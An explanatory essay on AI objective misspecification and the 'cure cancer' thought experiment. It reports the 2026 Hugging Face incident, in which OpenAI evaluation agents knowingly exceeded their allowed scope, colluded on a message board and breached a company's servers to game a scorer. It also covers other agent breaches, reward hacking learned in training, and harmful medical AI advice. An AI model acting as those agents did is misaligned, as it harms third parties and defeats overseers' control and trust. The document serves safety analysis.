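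In the cancer example, every way of using up the ten units is on the frontier. Suppose the proxy is w ln x + ln y, which counts everything else but gives cancer control w times its proper relative weight. The system then chooses x = 10w/(w + 1). At w = 9 it stops at (9, 1), which is exactly as good as producing nonsense, and any larger weight makes the result worse than nonsense. At w = 100 the true value is about −0.02, almost the same as in the row for 9.9. So an objective that badly undervalues something can produce nearly the same outcome as one that ignores it.

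A small error in the objective can also stop a system from reaching the real goal. In the main example in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the proxy gives a small reward for an instrumental goal, which is useful only as a step towards the real goal. Reaching the real goal earns a large reward but commits the agent to a very long stay in an ordinary state, which lowers its average reward. An agent that maximises its average reward therefore stays at the instrumental goal. By analogy, a system that earned a little for each promising trial might keep running them forever.

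These results show that dangerous proxies exist, but they don't show that developers are likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues illustrate this with a railway junction that has four settings, which people value at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0. The last setting causes a crash. A proxy that gives the first three the same values but values the crash at 1 is wrong about only one setting, yet a system that maximises it will crash the trains. But nobody has explained why training would produce that error. Cross and colleagues admit that their model gives no probability of catastrophe, because it doesn't include how likely training is to produce each proxy.

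How a proxy's errors are distributed also matters. Among the highest-scoring candidates, a high score may reflect a large error more than real merit. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), selecting harder for the proxy eventually becomes useless if very large errors are somewhat common relative to very good results, and harmful if they are more common still. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

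In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) try to show that catastrophe is the normal result for a capable enough agent. They compare two kinds of ignorance. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network just falls over, while a superintelligent robot pursuing an arbitrary objective may rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. Incompetence is safe in this setting, and the danger comes from extraordinary competence. This applies less well to medical advice, where incompetence can harm people who follow it.

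They then prove a lower bound on how much information about people's preferences an objective must contain before a fully capable agent will do no worse than a chosen safety threshold:

information needed ≥ (1 / p) × D

Here p measures attainability. Each outcome has an average chance, across possible environments, that a capable agent aiming at it could bring it about, and p is the highest of these averages. D, a statistical measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, grows as the threshold rises above the level an arbitrary objective would deliver. The formula treats both the threshold and that level as probabilities.

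How prohibitive this bound is depends on the numbers. If the threshold is 0.5, the figure for an arbitrary objective is 0.001 and p is one in a million, then D is about 4 bits and the bound is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. That amount would be no obstacle, but since it is a lower bound, the objective might need more. Marklund and colleagues reach prohibitive amounts by supposing that a single outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes to specify, and that a safe objective would need a contingency plan listing millions or billions of outcomes.

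The bound also assumes that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other, so a system that learned it was bad to kill patients in one hospital could not infer that it was bad to kill patients in the next. Marklund and colleagues call this a limitation and prove a second version in which outcomes come in groups of equal value. They argue that the system would probably still need an enormous amount of information. But the second version only partly removes the limitation, because learning about one group still reveals nothing about another.

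### Holding things still, or checking often

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies, assuming also that U is concave, C is convex and both are smooth. The first is a robot that leaves every unmentioned attribute unchanged. If its proxy is the human's own utility function with those attributes held constant, every gain in the proxy is an equal gain in utility. But the robot must avoid affecting a presumably large set of things that nobody has listed for it, and it may achieve very little. In the worked example, keeping y at 9 leaves x at 1, the same result as if the robot had produced nonsense. The remedy can do better when some resources are unused or when the proxy names several attributes that the robot can trade against one another.

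The second remedy is for the human to check at regular intervals and then change the proxy, leave it alone or switch the robot off. This doesn't help against the worst possible robot, which might destroy a vast amount of an attribute the proxy omits to gain a tiny amount of one it includes. With that robot, the best result the human can guarantee is no gain, by switching it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an *efficient* robot, which sacrifices omitted attributes only to improve included ones.

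If the robot is efficient, the human should name the attributes that currently have the highest sensitivities, because small improvements in the proxy are then sure to improve utility. In the logarithmic version of the worked example, the sensitivities are 1/x and 1/y. At the start, an extra unit of resources does about nine times as much good in cancer control as elsewhere, so the human asks for cancer control. The human stops the robot at (5, 5), where the sensitivities are equal and utility is highest.

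This works only if the robot moves slowly compared with the time between checks. A robot that went from 1 to 9.99 between two checks would already have done the damage. The robot must also not interfere with the human's ability to change the proxy. Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state in the model, but only if the assumptions behind both hold.

### Systems that do not maximise

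These arguments mostly don't apply to a system that merely follows the wrong rule. A simple image classifier may flawlessly apply the rule that red objects are doors if every door in its training pictures was red. This causes little trouble because the classifier only produces labels. A thermostat with the wrong setting does act on the world, but it doesn't search for new ways to heat the house.

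The argument from selection applies only to a system that can compare many plans and carry out the one it ranks highest. That ability is the main reason to regard competent pursuit of the wrong goal as worse than other ways machine learning fails in new situations. When a system's ability breaks down along with its objective, its behaviour usually isn't organised enough to steer the world towards any particular outcome. Competent pursuit of the wrong goal can also happen in a familiar situation, as in the worked example, where the situation doesn't change.

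One response is to judge a system's actions rather than its results, for instance by training it to imitate people. A system that copied oncologists would have no reason to launch missiles, but it would also have trouble finding a cure that no oncologist knows how to find. Marklund and colleagues point out that judging results is attractive because a designer can reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it.

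Another response is to ask for enough instead of as much as possible. The *Superintelligence FAQ* contrasts finding the first hundred digits of pi with finding as many digits as possible in a year. The second goal gives a system a reason to seize every computer in the world. A *satisficer*, which accepts any plan that meets a target, has no such reason once it has met the target. In the worked example, a target of x = 5 would give the ideal result. But medicines and missiles both meet a target of "at least a 50% chance within five years". A satisficer would take whichever it considered first, so lowering the target makes the lethal plan less certain but doesn't rule it out.

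Cross and colleagues suggest *quantilizers*, which pick at random from the top fraction of plans instead of always taking the best one. Suppose that one plan in 100,000 is catastrophic and that all the catastrophic plans score in the top 1%. A maximiser would certainly choose a catastrophic plan if it ranked first, while a quantilizer picking from the top 1% would choose one with a probability of 0.1%. That is much safer for a single decision, but over a thousand independent decisions the chance of at least one catastrophe rises to about 63%.

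Marklund and colleagues prove a more encouraging result about limited optimization, which they call Goldilocks' Law. They start from the best policies available to an agent that knows nothing and penalize the agent for moving far from them. If some of those policies are better than others, some combination of objective and level of optimization beats the starting point, however little information people can convey. The right level lies between zero and the maximum, just as any value of x between 1 and 9 beats nonsense in the worked example. Developers already use similar limits when they keep a language model close to its earlier version during further training, or stop training early, but the theorem doesn't specify where the safe range ends.

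### A simulated patient

Stuart Armstrong proposed letting an AI optimise without restraint in a simulation, where there is nothing real to damage. In *AI, cure this fake person's fake cancer!*, he imagines an extremely detailed computer model of a sealed room containing a person with advanced cancer, a month's supplies, surgical tools and equipment for mixing chemicals. The AI's preferences concern only what happens in this room, and its goal is for the simulated person to be alive and free of cancer.

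Armstrong expects the AI to begin by killing the patient, exploiting some loophole in the definition of "alive and not having cancer". The researchers then tighten the definition, reset the room and run it again. After a few rounds the AI may produce something they would recognise as a cure, and they can study how it worked and adapt it for real patients. The objective is still incomplete, but the early failures happen where people can notice them and start over, much as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's human does by checking often.

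The proposal needs a nearly perfect model of a human, which Armstrong says would require at least a whole-brain emulation. He also warns that too much testing and adjusting becomes an optimization process that selects for whatever people approve of. And he rejects using the room as a test for releasing a well-behaved AI into the world, because the room and the world are too different.

In the comments, one reader pointed out that if the simulated patient is conscious, the researchers have built "a very good torture chamber". Armstrong admitted he hadn't considered this. He thought deliberate torture was unlikely, though a painful death was possible, and said he knew people who might volunteer if it cured cancer worldwide.

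Another commenter doubted that the room would stay sealed. An AI whose only goal is to win a video game might look up its opponents' real identities and blackmail them, because the real world affects the game. Likewise, the surest way to keep simulated patients healthy might be to stop the researchers from giving them cancer. A third commenter answered that the AI would be a pure planner with a fixed model containing only the room, so it would treat the task as a very large mathematics problem.

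The commenter who had raised the video game replied that an AI unable to revise its model could use the tools in the room but could not invent new ones, which was the reason for wanting the AI. The defender disagreed, arguing that a model that includes the laws of physics already allows for every possible drug. This argument depends on an even better model than the one Armstrong asked for, and Armstrong considered the problem of working with a worse model unsolved.

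## Whether an AI that understands the request would still use harmful means

An AI able to end cancer would also know that nobody wanted it to do so by killing people. This is probably the most damaging objection to the thought experiment, because the story seems to require a system that can get into missile bases but misunderstands the request "cure cancer". A system that misunderstood people that badly would be unlikely to get past the guards, and if it does understand them, its decision to kill people still needs an explanation.

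The objection works best against versions of the thought experiment in which the machine takes its orders too literally. The Brookings commentary *The HAL dilemma* (2025) compares modern AI systems to genies and warns that a system told to end poverty might get rid of the poor. Language models rarely make this kind of mistake because they learn from vast amounts of human writing, in which people who talk about ending poverty do not mean killing the poor. A current chatbot asked for a plan to end poverty will suggest measures such as creating jobs and giving people cash.

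### Knowing and caring

The classic reply is that the system would understand what its designers meant by "cure cancer" but might not be motivated to do what they meant. Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* compares it to people who use contraception. Humans evolved a desire for sex because sex led to children. People know this and use condoms anyway, because they are motivated by the desire itself, not by the reason it evolved.

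In *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses*, Sotala (2015) uses the name "indifference thesis" for the claim that an AI can harm people without being hostile to them, if it doesn't care about some of the things they care about. Sotala was answering Richard Loosemore, a critic of stories about such AIs, and separated this thesis from a second one, that human values are hard to build in for some reason beyond the general difficulty of building AI. The indifference thesis is much easier to defend, because it requires only that a system which understands people and ignores them is possible, whether or not anybody is likely to make one.

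If the AI understands what its programmer wants, an obvious response is to tell it to cure cancer in that way. Alexander replies that the quickest method may then be to manipulate the programmer into wanting a nuclear war. The instruction could instead refer to what the programmer wants now, before any manipulation, and Alexander's answer to that is "Maybe". He worries that the wording may hide a flaw, that someone would have to translate it into formal mathematics, and that if it did work, one person would have a frightening amount of power. The worry about translation applies least today, since developers now give language models instructions in ordinary English.

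### What the reply assumes about goals

The reply is most natural if a designer writes a system's goals as a separate part, so that adding knowledge doesn't change them. Bostrom was thinking of this kind of system when he wrote that an AI need not care about loyalty, fairness or reputation. Its one fundamental goal might be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He thought such a goal would be easier to build than a human-like set of values, which is plausible if somebody has to write the values down.

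Language models, by contrast, learn a great deal about what people value from text before developers train them to follow instructions and refuse some requests. They aren't programmed with an explicit goal of minimising cancer. Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* asks whether leading pessimists about AI should now think the problem easier than they once did, given that GPT-4 seems to follow directions and keep within moral constraints fairly well. His point is about behaviour, and he says he isn't accusing them of having thought that AIs would fail to understand human values. If models do what people intend, as well as understanding it, the gap between knowing what people value and caring about it is smaller than the contraception analogy suggests.

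Defenders of the reply argue that a weak system's good behaviour is poor evidence of how a strong one will behave. In an example from Bostrom's 2014 book, an AI's final goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can only do this by pleasing the sponsor in the usual ways. Later it becomes clever enough to put electrodes in the sponsor's brain, which works better. Its goal has not changed, and it need not have been pretending earlier. It had fewer options then, like the system that works on medicines until it can reach the missiles.

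That may be right, but if no amount of good behaviour can count against the claim, it needs other evidence to support it. Useful evidence would come from cases where a system could take an unauthorised option, wrote down that it was unauthorised, and then either took it or didn't. OpenAI's own tests produced many such cases in July 2026.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was measuring how good two models were at hacking, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that it did not intend to release. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent (a copy of the model that works through a task on its own) has to break into a target program through one specified flaw and bring back a "flag" as proof. The agents were clearly told that only the specified flaw was allowed and that any other approach would fail. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from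 doing dangerous cyber work, to find out the most they could do.

Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that no model has ever solved 198 of them, or 22%, and ExploitGym's creators estimate that roughly 30% to 40% of targets are impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks began looking for ways to cheat and came across one another as a result.

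The fullest account of what followed is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Two of them work at METR and the third is chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI working with about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. Roughly 1,200 of them found a message board that other agents had improvised, and used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Some 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model.

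According to OpenAI's report, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. A large share of the agents stopped running early on 12 July, probably because an outside process ended their runs, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity on its own side until 19 July. It told Hugging Face on 20 July and made its part public on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

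### What the agents were after

The evidence about motive is each agent's chain of thought, the text a model writes while working out what to do. OpenAI's report treats the attack as a familiar kind of reward hacking, in which the agents were looking for the answers. Wijk and colleagues reached a somewhat different conclusion, that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents hardly needed answers, because within hours of the board's first message they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had also read the ExploitGym paper and concluded from it that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by the wrong route.

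The investigators had an AI system tag the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour. An agent could have several.

| Reason found in the agent's chain of thought | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
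| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the system had to assign each agent one main reason, it chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30. Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check these labels closely. The two reports also differ less than they seem to, because most of the agents gave both reasons.

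OpenAI did not use a scorer that read transcripts, so the agents could have had a perfect score by handing in the flags they already had. Instead, hundreds of them broke into a company's servers to get around a check that nobody was going to make. The attack was skilled but based on a mistaken belief. The cure-cancer story leaves out this combination, because Alexander's machine is wrong only about what matters.

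The agents' behavior also fits poorly with the picture of a machine that pursues one goal to the end. Some ended their own runs, or risked ending them, to collect information that could only help others. One still had a very large budget left when other agents urged it to give up its run for an experiment. It hesitated, judged that its own chances were probably near zero already, and wrote "Sacrifice rational". Others said in their reasoning that sharing a discovery would not help their own task, but shared it anyway.

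### What the agents knew

At first it seemed possible that the agents hadn't realised they were doing anything wrong. Fortune (2026) reported on 29 July that they may not have considered the work cheating. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's postmortem, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been fairly cautious. If the agents had only misjudged the limits of the exercise, the objection from understanding would still hold, and the remedy would be a model that understands its instructions better.

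The transcripts, which the investigators described four weeks later, suggest the opposite. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Another noted that exploiting outside infrastructure was beyond the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues checked 10 to 30 transcripts for this question and found no agent that had decided the attack was an intended part of the task. Carreira's remark still seems fair. The agents showed little sign of wanting to hurt Hugging Face. It mattered to them chiefly as a place that might hold useful information, which is very close to what Sotala meant by indifference.

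These agents were told plainly which route was allowed, understood the instruction, and put a great deal of effort into getting around it. A genie, by contrast, does what it is told and causes harm by following the wording too literally.

The agents' understanding that the activity was wrong did have some effect. One agent recognised it as malicious and did not take part. Another found that it could delete or reboot Hugging Face's machines and chose not to on ethical grounds, though it kept using stolen credentials. A third proposed to the board that it email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. A fellow agent vetoed this as social engineering, which means tricking people into giving access, and the email was apparently never sent. Such scruples about an email are odd during a break-in, but they suggest that what a model has learned about human norms can influence its actions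 as well as its descriptions of them.

Usually this was not enough. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six in which an agent considered alerting a human or reporting the activity outside the board, but none did. One decided that reporting some exposed credentials was not its task. Some reported to the message board instead, as though it were the proper authority.

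A chain of thought is not a perfect record of why a model acts, and this inquiry had further weaknesses. There was so much material that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to read most of it. They could not rule out that it had misled them, and they thought its summaries might be too charitable to the agents. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from their report, though the investigators say the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* called the terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted the kind of access that American air-crash investigators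 have. Still, the agents' explicit remarks about scope are hard to dismiss, especially since many of them were picked out by a model that may have favored the agents.

### How training could produce this

If the agents knew the limits, something other than ignorance led them to exceed them. The classic explanation is usually that a badly written goal gives a system an aim that its knowledge of human wishes doesn't control, but OpenAI's report describes a messier process.

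During training, the models involved sometimes earned rewards by going outside the limits of a task. In one case, an agent had to recreate software that it could test but not see. It found a way to reach the original, copied it exactly, and received the reward. In another, the agent had to publish a post whose "updated" time matched a given value, but its interface had no way to set the time. It gained more control of the system than anyone had intended and used that control to change the time. Rewards in such cases made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI reviewed the training records and found that out-of-bounds probing had increased over one of the runs that produced the model.

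The company suspects that the teamwork came from training too. It trains its models to cooperate through an official tool, and it believes the habit spread to agents that had found each other's notes by chance.

So the model had learned the ordinary meaning of permission from human text, and later training sometimes rewarded it for ignoring permission. The classic reply holds up here, even though its early defenders had in mind a hand-written goal and this model had none. The case also somewhat weakens Barnett's argument, since a model may do what people intend on nearly all of its tasks and still have learned to do something else on the ones it can't solve.

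The same report partly supports the objection. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. This tendency can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) and surrounding software. OpenAI made the measurement itself, and "can" suggests the favourable end of a range. Even so, a model indifferent to what people wanted should not respond so strongly to a change in instructions and setting.

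### Other recorded cases

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations going back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) adds that a malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. The evaluations were misconfigured, and a model might attack a real company because it mistakenly believes the company is part of the exercise. The breaches alone don't show whether the models knew their targets were real.

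The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 test runs. They came from 10 of the runs, or about 8%. A comparable rate is difficult to get from the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI launched "at least tens of thousands" of agents and the investigators studied the ones that had found the board. Neither the 8% rate nor the Hugging Face figures can be applied to ordinary chatbot use, such as asking about a tax return.

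In each of these cases, models doing an assigned task acted in ways that nobody had authorised. The harm was far smaller than in the cancer story. Hugging Face lost control of some servers and some private code, and had to clean up. The investigators had agreed not to examine whether the agents would have done something much worse in other circumstances. About the only evidence on that point is that one agent refused to delete Hugging Face's machines, which is slightly reassuring.

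### The case for human error

Some people read the whole episode as a failure by OpenAI's staff. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) stresses gaps in monitoring and governance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments and failed to act on them.

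OpenAI's own chronology contains plenty of evidence for their argument. In May, agents were already leaving each other notes and getting onto the internet when they shouldn't have been, and an internal team saw some of it. On 27 June, an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked a shared internal service offline. OpenAI investigated, closed the holes it found, and restarted the evaluations on 7 July. Agents were on the open internet again the next day. People had also chosen to switch off the production safeguards and to give some agents budgets that let them run for days, and had unintentionally assigned impossible tasks.

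Nearly all of this is true, and it largely explains why nobody stopped the attack sooner. It also explains part of the agents' behaviour. OpenAI trained the research model while the unofficial board and internet access were available, so better supervision in May might have produced a different model in July.

The other reading is that the agents' behaviour was a problem in its own right. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls their actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", and CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the company considered the incident as much a failure of alignment as of security. One of the three investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the incident a major warning shot that might be the last.

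These readings conflict less than they seem. Calling the failure "human error" assigns responsibility to people, who are responsible for every system they build, including the imaginary one with the defective goal. A safety failure, in the sense used here, depends on the harmful means a system uses, and those would have been the same however many alerts the staff missed. The readings do point to different repairs. Stronger isolation and quicker alerts would have contained these agents, but would not have changed what they did on finding that a task was impossible. OpenAI says it is working on both containment and the agents' behavior.

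## When useless or wrong output does serious harm

The Hugging Face agents did damage because they were skilled. An AI system can also hurt people by getting an ordinary question wrong. The cure-cancer argument gives this little weight, because its first premise is that nonsense leaves the world close to the baseline. That premise depends on three conditions:

- Someone notices the error before acting on it.
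- People can undo whatever they did because of it.
- Nothing vital depended on a correct answer.

A laboratory that tests a worthless compound on cells in a dish can notice the error, undo its effects, and wait for a better answer. Noticing errors and undoing them can partly substitute for each other, since an error caught before anyone acts on it leaves nothing to undo, but neither helps a patient who needed the right answer that day.

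### Watson for Oncology

IBM sold Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended treatments for individual cancer patients, to hospitals around the world. In July 2018 the health news outlet STAT reported on internal IBM slides that described "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". The full story is in the AI Incident Database's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018).

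Andrew Norden, a senior doctor at IBM's health division, had presented the slides in June and July 2017. According to the slides, the problems came largely from how IBM and the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center had trained the program. It had learned from invented patients, and only one or two doctors had supplied the recommendations for each type of cancer. There were 635 training cases for lung cancer and 106 for ovarian cancer.

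In one example, Watson recommended chemotherapy and bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with newly diagnosed lung cancer and signs of severe bleeding. According to its label, bevacizumab can cause severe or fatal haemorrhage and should not be given to patients with serious bleeding.

There is no evidence that this advice hurt anyone. STAT said the documents did not mention harm to patients, and Memorial Sloan Kettering believed the recommendation came from system testing and never reached a real patient. Fortune (2018) wrote that "no patients were harmed", but the documents can't establish that. Neither can IBM's published studies, which measured how often Watson agreed with oncologists. According to one of the presentations, the design of these studies made negative findings unlikely, and a rigorous study might embarrass the company.

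If patients were safe, it was most likely because their doctors knew more than the program did. An oncologist should immediately see the problem with recommending bevacizumab for a patient with severe bleeding. Many customers also had a low opinion of Watson, and one doctor in Florida told IBM, "We can't use it for most cases." Doctors might have been less suspicious of the same mistake from a program with a better record.

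### Whether anyone notices

Cancer specialists often decide on treatment together at a meeting called a tumour board, which is about the best check an AI recommendation is likely to get. *When AI joins the table* evaluated a language model on decisions about soft tissue sarcoma. Two experts reviewed every output and found four cases of invented or unsupported content. In one, the model assumed that the patient had already had surgery, so it recommended follow-up radiotherapy. *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* tested two small models that a hospital can run itself. Board members flagged potentially hazardous advice in which a model sometimes left out further treatment for a patient with risk factors and sometimes recommended treatment for a patient without any.

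Ordinary clinics have weaker checks. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had physicians review 1,469 patient records from 16 primary care clinics in Kenya. Clinicians there could press a button to have OpenAI's GPT-4o comment on their notes. The reviewers judged that 115 of the responses (7.8%) contained actively harmful recommendations, and that 37 of those were a major safety concern.

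| What the clinician did with the harmful advice | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Appeared to adopt it fully | 25 | 22% |
| Appeared to adopt it partly | 42 | 37% |
| Did not act on it | 48 | 42% |

Even the 42% may overstate how often clinicians noticed a problem. They changed nothing in response to the model in 62% of all encounters, so they may have ignored some of the harmful advice along with everything else. Follow-up reviews found no adverse outcomes from the harmful advice. The tool also removed or reduced a risk in the clinician's original notes in 118 encounters.

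Members of the public are in an even worse position. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios to assess. Some used one of three language models, while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches and their own knowledge. The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, which was worse than the control group.

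One problem was that users left out symptoms the models needed. Users were also poor at telling good suggestions from bad. In these conversations, 34.0% of the conditions the models suggested were correct, compared with 38.7% of the conditions on the users' final lists. In an extreme case, two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. The models in this study (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions.

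A model could help its users by admitting when it is unsure. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots had to state their confidence with each answer. They reported high confidence in 95.6% of 1,665 ratings, including all 23 that classed an emergency as something less urgent.

Errors can also go unnoticed after they have hurt someone. *Large language model integrations in cancer decision-making*, a review of 56 papers, lists the limited systematic evaluation of harm as one of the field's main problems. In *Systemic AI Safety*, a framework for health services, Macrae (2026) starts by asking how anyone would know that an AI system had contributed to harming a patient. Until health services can answer that, a lack of reported injuries is weak evidence that none occurred.

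### Whether anyone can undo it

In July 2025 Gemini CLI, Google's AI coding assistant, lost the files of a product manager, Anuraag Gupta. According to the AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence*, the assistant tried to create a folder, misread the failed command as successful, and moved the files as though the folder existed. The AI Incident Database's *Gemini CLI* adds that the moves overwrote all but one of the files, and that attempts to reverse them reportedly failed.

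These details come from Gupta's own report. If they are right, this is a clear case of harmful incompetence. The assistant neither completed the task nor preserved what it was working on. Misreading an error is enough to explain what it did, without supposing it had another goal.

A larger data loss in April 2026 turned out better. PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses, was using the coding agent Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the agent deleted the main database with a single command, and the company's cloud provider's system let the same command wipe the backups. Service was disrupted for more than 30 hours, but MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* says the data was eventually recovered.

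The data was lost within nine seconds, too quickly for anyone to step in, so the lasting harm depended on whether it could be restored. PocketOS lost far more at first than Gupta did, but only his loss appears to have been permanent.

Many medical mistakes can't be undone. Doctors can stop a drug, but they can't reverse a fatal haemorrhage, and a patient who spends six months on a worthless compound doesn't get those months back. Drug trials start with a small number of volunteers partly to limit how many people are harmed before someone finds the error.

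### Whether someone needed the right answer

Telling someone with a medical emergency to wait can harm them. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which gives health guidance directly to the public. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote 60 patient descriptions and submitted each in 16 versions, varying details such as race, sex and whether a friend had played down the symptoms. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%), the system advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department.

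Those 64 responses came from only four descriptions, covering an asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In one asthma case, the system identified rising carbon dioxide as an early sign of failing breathing, but then treated it as reassuring that the patient was "still speaking in full sentences". It made no such error in 128 responses to four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis.

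The 52% figure also depends on the form of the test, which required a single letter from A to D and forbade clarifying questions. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues gave the basic versions of the same descriptions to six other models. The models underrated the emergencies 17% of the time with the original prompt and 50% of the time when they could answer a more natural message freely. But every free-text error was advice to see someone the same day, which the scoring counted as "within 24–48 hours". The researchers could not test ChatGPT Health itself. Together, the two studies show that these systems sometimes tell a person in danger to wait, but don't give a dependable rate.

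Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, measured the harm caused by giving no useful answer. They built 100 cases from questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. A panel of physicians rated thousands of possible actions for benefit and harm. The researchers compared 20 language models and four clinical AI tools that look up medical sources.

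The share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% for the best system to 24.6% for the worst. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as a missing test or referral. An incomplete answer can look just like a complete one, so it is harder to catch than gibberish. The true rates may be somewhat lower, because the automatic grader often counted an action as missing when the model's answer only implied it.

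Wu and colleagues also scored an imaginary adviser that recommends nothing. It had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any of the models. A patient is in roughly the same position when an AI system gives a nonsense answer, the doctor rightly discards it, and no other help arrives.

A useless answer changes nothing for a patient who had no other source of advice. But if the AI took the place of a specialist who would have answered, it has left the patient worse off, even though it recommended nothing dangerous. Wu and colleagues stress that withholding AI advice can also do harm. In their randomised study of 101 physicians, those with AI assistance wrote better treatment plans than those without it.

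### When the wrong answer is about safety

All three conditions can fail at once if the output is research on whether an AI system is safe. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, an essay that accompanied an April 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that having AI systems do this research is very important and has a real chance of working. He also tries to distinguish the ways it could fail.

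*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes one version of the plan. Developers build agents that can write code, run experiments and design evaluations, and then confirm that the agents aren't scheming, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. This check is meant to catch sabotage, but an agent with no hidden objective can still be wrong.

Suppose such an agent designs a test of whether a new model stays within the limits of its tasks, but includes only tasks that the model can solve. The test would miss a model that, like the Hugging Face agents, looks for ways to cheat when it is stuck. The new model passes, the company releases it, and it later breaks into someone's servers. The break-in is a safety failure by the new model, but the research agent's capability failure in designing the test let it happen.

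The company relied on the test to find out whether the model was safe, and nobody would have had much reason to recheck it because it gave the result the company was hoping for. If outsiders had already copied the model, the company might be unable to undo the release. Gibberish would have done much less harm, since no one would release a model based on it.

A reader commenting on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argued that safety research is harder to automate than capabilities work. Revenue eventually shows whether a system is useful, and developers can try again if it disappoints. But alignment has to be judged by people who may be mistaken, and a failure may be final.

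This contrast is slightly overstated. Other researchers can rerun an experiment or try to break a test, and small failures after a limited release also provide evidence. Errors are harder to find in theoretical arguments about systems that nobody has built yet, which is one reason to begin by automating experimental work. A company can also keep its other safeguards in place after a favourable result, in which case a bad test may only waste time.

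### How safety engineers classify failures

Engineers who build protective equipment classify failures by their consequences. IEC 61508, the main international standard for safety-related electronic systems, separates *safe* failures from *dangerous* ones, and classifies dangerous failures by whether the system's own checks detect them. For example, a device designed to shut off an overheating gas burner fails safely if it shuts off a healthy burner. It fails dangerously if it jams and can no longer shut the burner off. If a self-test finds the jam and cuts the gas by another route, the dangerous failure is classed as detected.

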